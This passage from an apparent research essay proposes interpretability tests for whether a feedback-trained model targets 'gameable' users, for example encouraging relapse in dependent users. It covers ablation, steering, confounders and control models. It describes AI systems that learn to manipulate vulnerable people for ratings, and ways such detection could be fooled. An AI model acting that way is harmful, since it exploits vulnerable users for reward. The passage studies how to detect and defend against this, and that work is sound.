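where v is the hint's average direction, scaled to length 1. Setting α to 1 removes that part of the activation exactly, and larger values push past zero. In Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction at α = 5 lowered the share of films associated with the hinted race by 9–13 percentage points, while a random direction had almost no effect. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 points.

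Removing one attribute's influence without disturbing another's was harder. In conversations that hinted at two attributes, films associated with the targeted attribute appeared significantly less often in seven of 18 settings, and the other attribute's influence stayed the same in only three of those seven. An attempt to remove manipulation aimed at some users could easily remove useful personalization too.

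### Which results would count

Researchers should set the criteria before looking at the features, because a dictionary of 100,000 features will nearly always contain one that sounds like manipulation. They also have to confirm that the trained model gives worse advice to gameable users than the control model does.

Suppose the trained model encourages a relapse in 80% of conversations with gameable users and 5% of the rest. Localization would be strongly supported if removing one direction, or a handful, cut the 80% to near the control's rate while removing random directions barely changed it. Adding the direction for other users should also raise the 5%. Both tests are necessary because adding and removing a feature can give different results. Vetter and colleagues found that the features that best induced misalignment in their Qwen and Gemma 2 models failed to remove it across subjects.

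The result should also hold for people and problems that played no part in choosing the direction. If the researcher finds the direction in conversations about gambling and drinking, she should test it on theft and overspending, with new wording for the traits. Testing on new subjects makes it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting particular words. In one case Garg examined, probes trained on number comparisons to detect whether a statement is true were right 97% of the time on translations, while a text-only classifier got 49%, no better than guessing.

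If the encouragement stayed near 80% after the researcher removed every feature with a large D, that would be evidence against localization in those features. Small patching effects at many layers would be evidence against localization more generally, as would finding that removing a direction reduced the encouragement only by making the model incoherent. If removing the direction lowered the encouragement to 50%, that would suggest the direction is one of several mechanisms behind it. If each random seed produced a different direction, a developer could still repair one model but couldn't reuse its direction on the next.

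Finding no feature with a large D would be much weaker evidence, because the dictionary may lack the right feature or the researcher may have read the wrong layer. The difference in advice would still show that the model was targeting gameable users.

### When nobody knows which trait matters

The two-by-two comparison requires the researcher to sort users by whether they are gameable, and sorting them wrongly can hide the manipulation. If only half of the users labelled gameable are gameable, and 2% of the other group are too, D falls from 0.73 to about 0.35, which might still be detectable. But Williams and colleagues trained one model to target people who like red. Sorting that model's users by gullibility would put equal shares of red-lovers in both groups, and D would be zero.

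The trait that makes users gameable can also vary with the topic. When Eshuijs and colleagues adapted the 2024 experiments, gameable users in therapy conversations were insecure and easily persuaded, those asking political questions were entrenched in their views, and those seeking advice phrased their messages as requests for validation. A "vulnerable user" label would fit the therapy users but probably not the political ones.

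A developer has users' ratings, so it can sort users by their feedback without a theory of their personality. It can have a judge mark harmful replies in the training data, then group users by whether they rewarded those replies. The developer could then look for traits that distinguish the groups and test each one with paired prompts. Real users rate few replies, so many would remain unsorted, and some thumbs up would be accidental.

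Without the ratings, an outsider has to discover what the model infers about its users. Holmov and colleagues' method requires a list of attributes in advance. Choi and colleagues' decoder is more flexible. They trained it on 74 attributes, and it could also answer questions about attributes outside its training data. But the researcher still has to ask about the right attribute, which may be hard to guess, such as whether the user likes red.

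### Distress, trust and appropriate care

A feature that responds to gameable users may actually be responding to something that often accompanies gameability. For example, people who depend on a chatbot may also be more upset or write about more serious problems. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their study, where a hint about the user's background also introduces a subject that may influence the recommendations directly.

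The researcher could vary the suspected confounder separately by writing four versions of each conversation, in which the user is either dependent or independent and either calm or distressed. If the feature rises for distressed users whether or not they are dependent, it tracks distress. If it rises only for users who are both dependent and distressed, the model may exploit dependence only when someone is upset, and a test with calm users would miss it. Yan and colleagues found a similar interaction in Llama 3 8B. Hinting that the user was Black instead of White raised the share of race-associated films by 26 percentage points when the conversation also suggested a woman, but by only 10 when it suggested a man.

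Some traits may be too entangled to separate this way. In all three models that Holmov and colleagues studied, the direction from sceptical to trusting users was nearly the same as the direction from adversarial to benign users, and as two others related to tolerance of errors and friendliness (average cosine similarity 0.91). Subtracting "trusting" from a manipulative model might therefore make it treat the user as adversarial and refuse to answer. The model would then give less harmful advice, and the experiment would appear to have found the cause even though the learned link was intact. Making the same edit to the control would help to detect this, because if the edit makes models treat users as adversarial in general, the control should refuse more often too.

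The hardest objection is that good care also depends on the user. A chatbot should probably mention a crisis line to someone who sounds desperate but not to someone asking for a class project. Yan and colleagues make a similar point about children, who may benefit from age-appropriate recommendations that an edit would remove. A large D therefore shows that training changed how differently the model treats two groups, but not that the change was harmful.

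Comparing with the control can also reveal manipulation by omission. Suppose training on sound ratings makes the control warn dependent users more firmly, so a caution feature rises from 0.10 to 0.70 for them and from 0.10 to 0.15 for others. The feature's D is then 0.55. If the feature stays at 0.10 for both groups in the model trained on harmful ratings, its D there is zero, and subtracting the control's D gives −0.55. A researcher who ranked only positive values would miss this difference.

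Someone still has to decide which differences are acceptable. Choi and colleagues suggest asking whether a fully informed user would endorse the personalized behaviour. The man who has stopped taking his medicine would probably endorse a reply without jargon, but not one without the warning.
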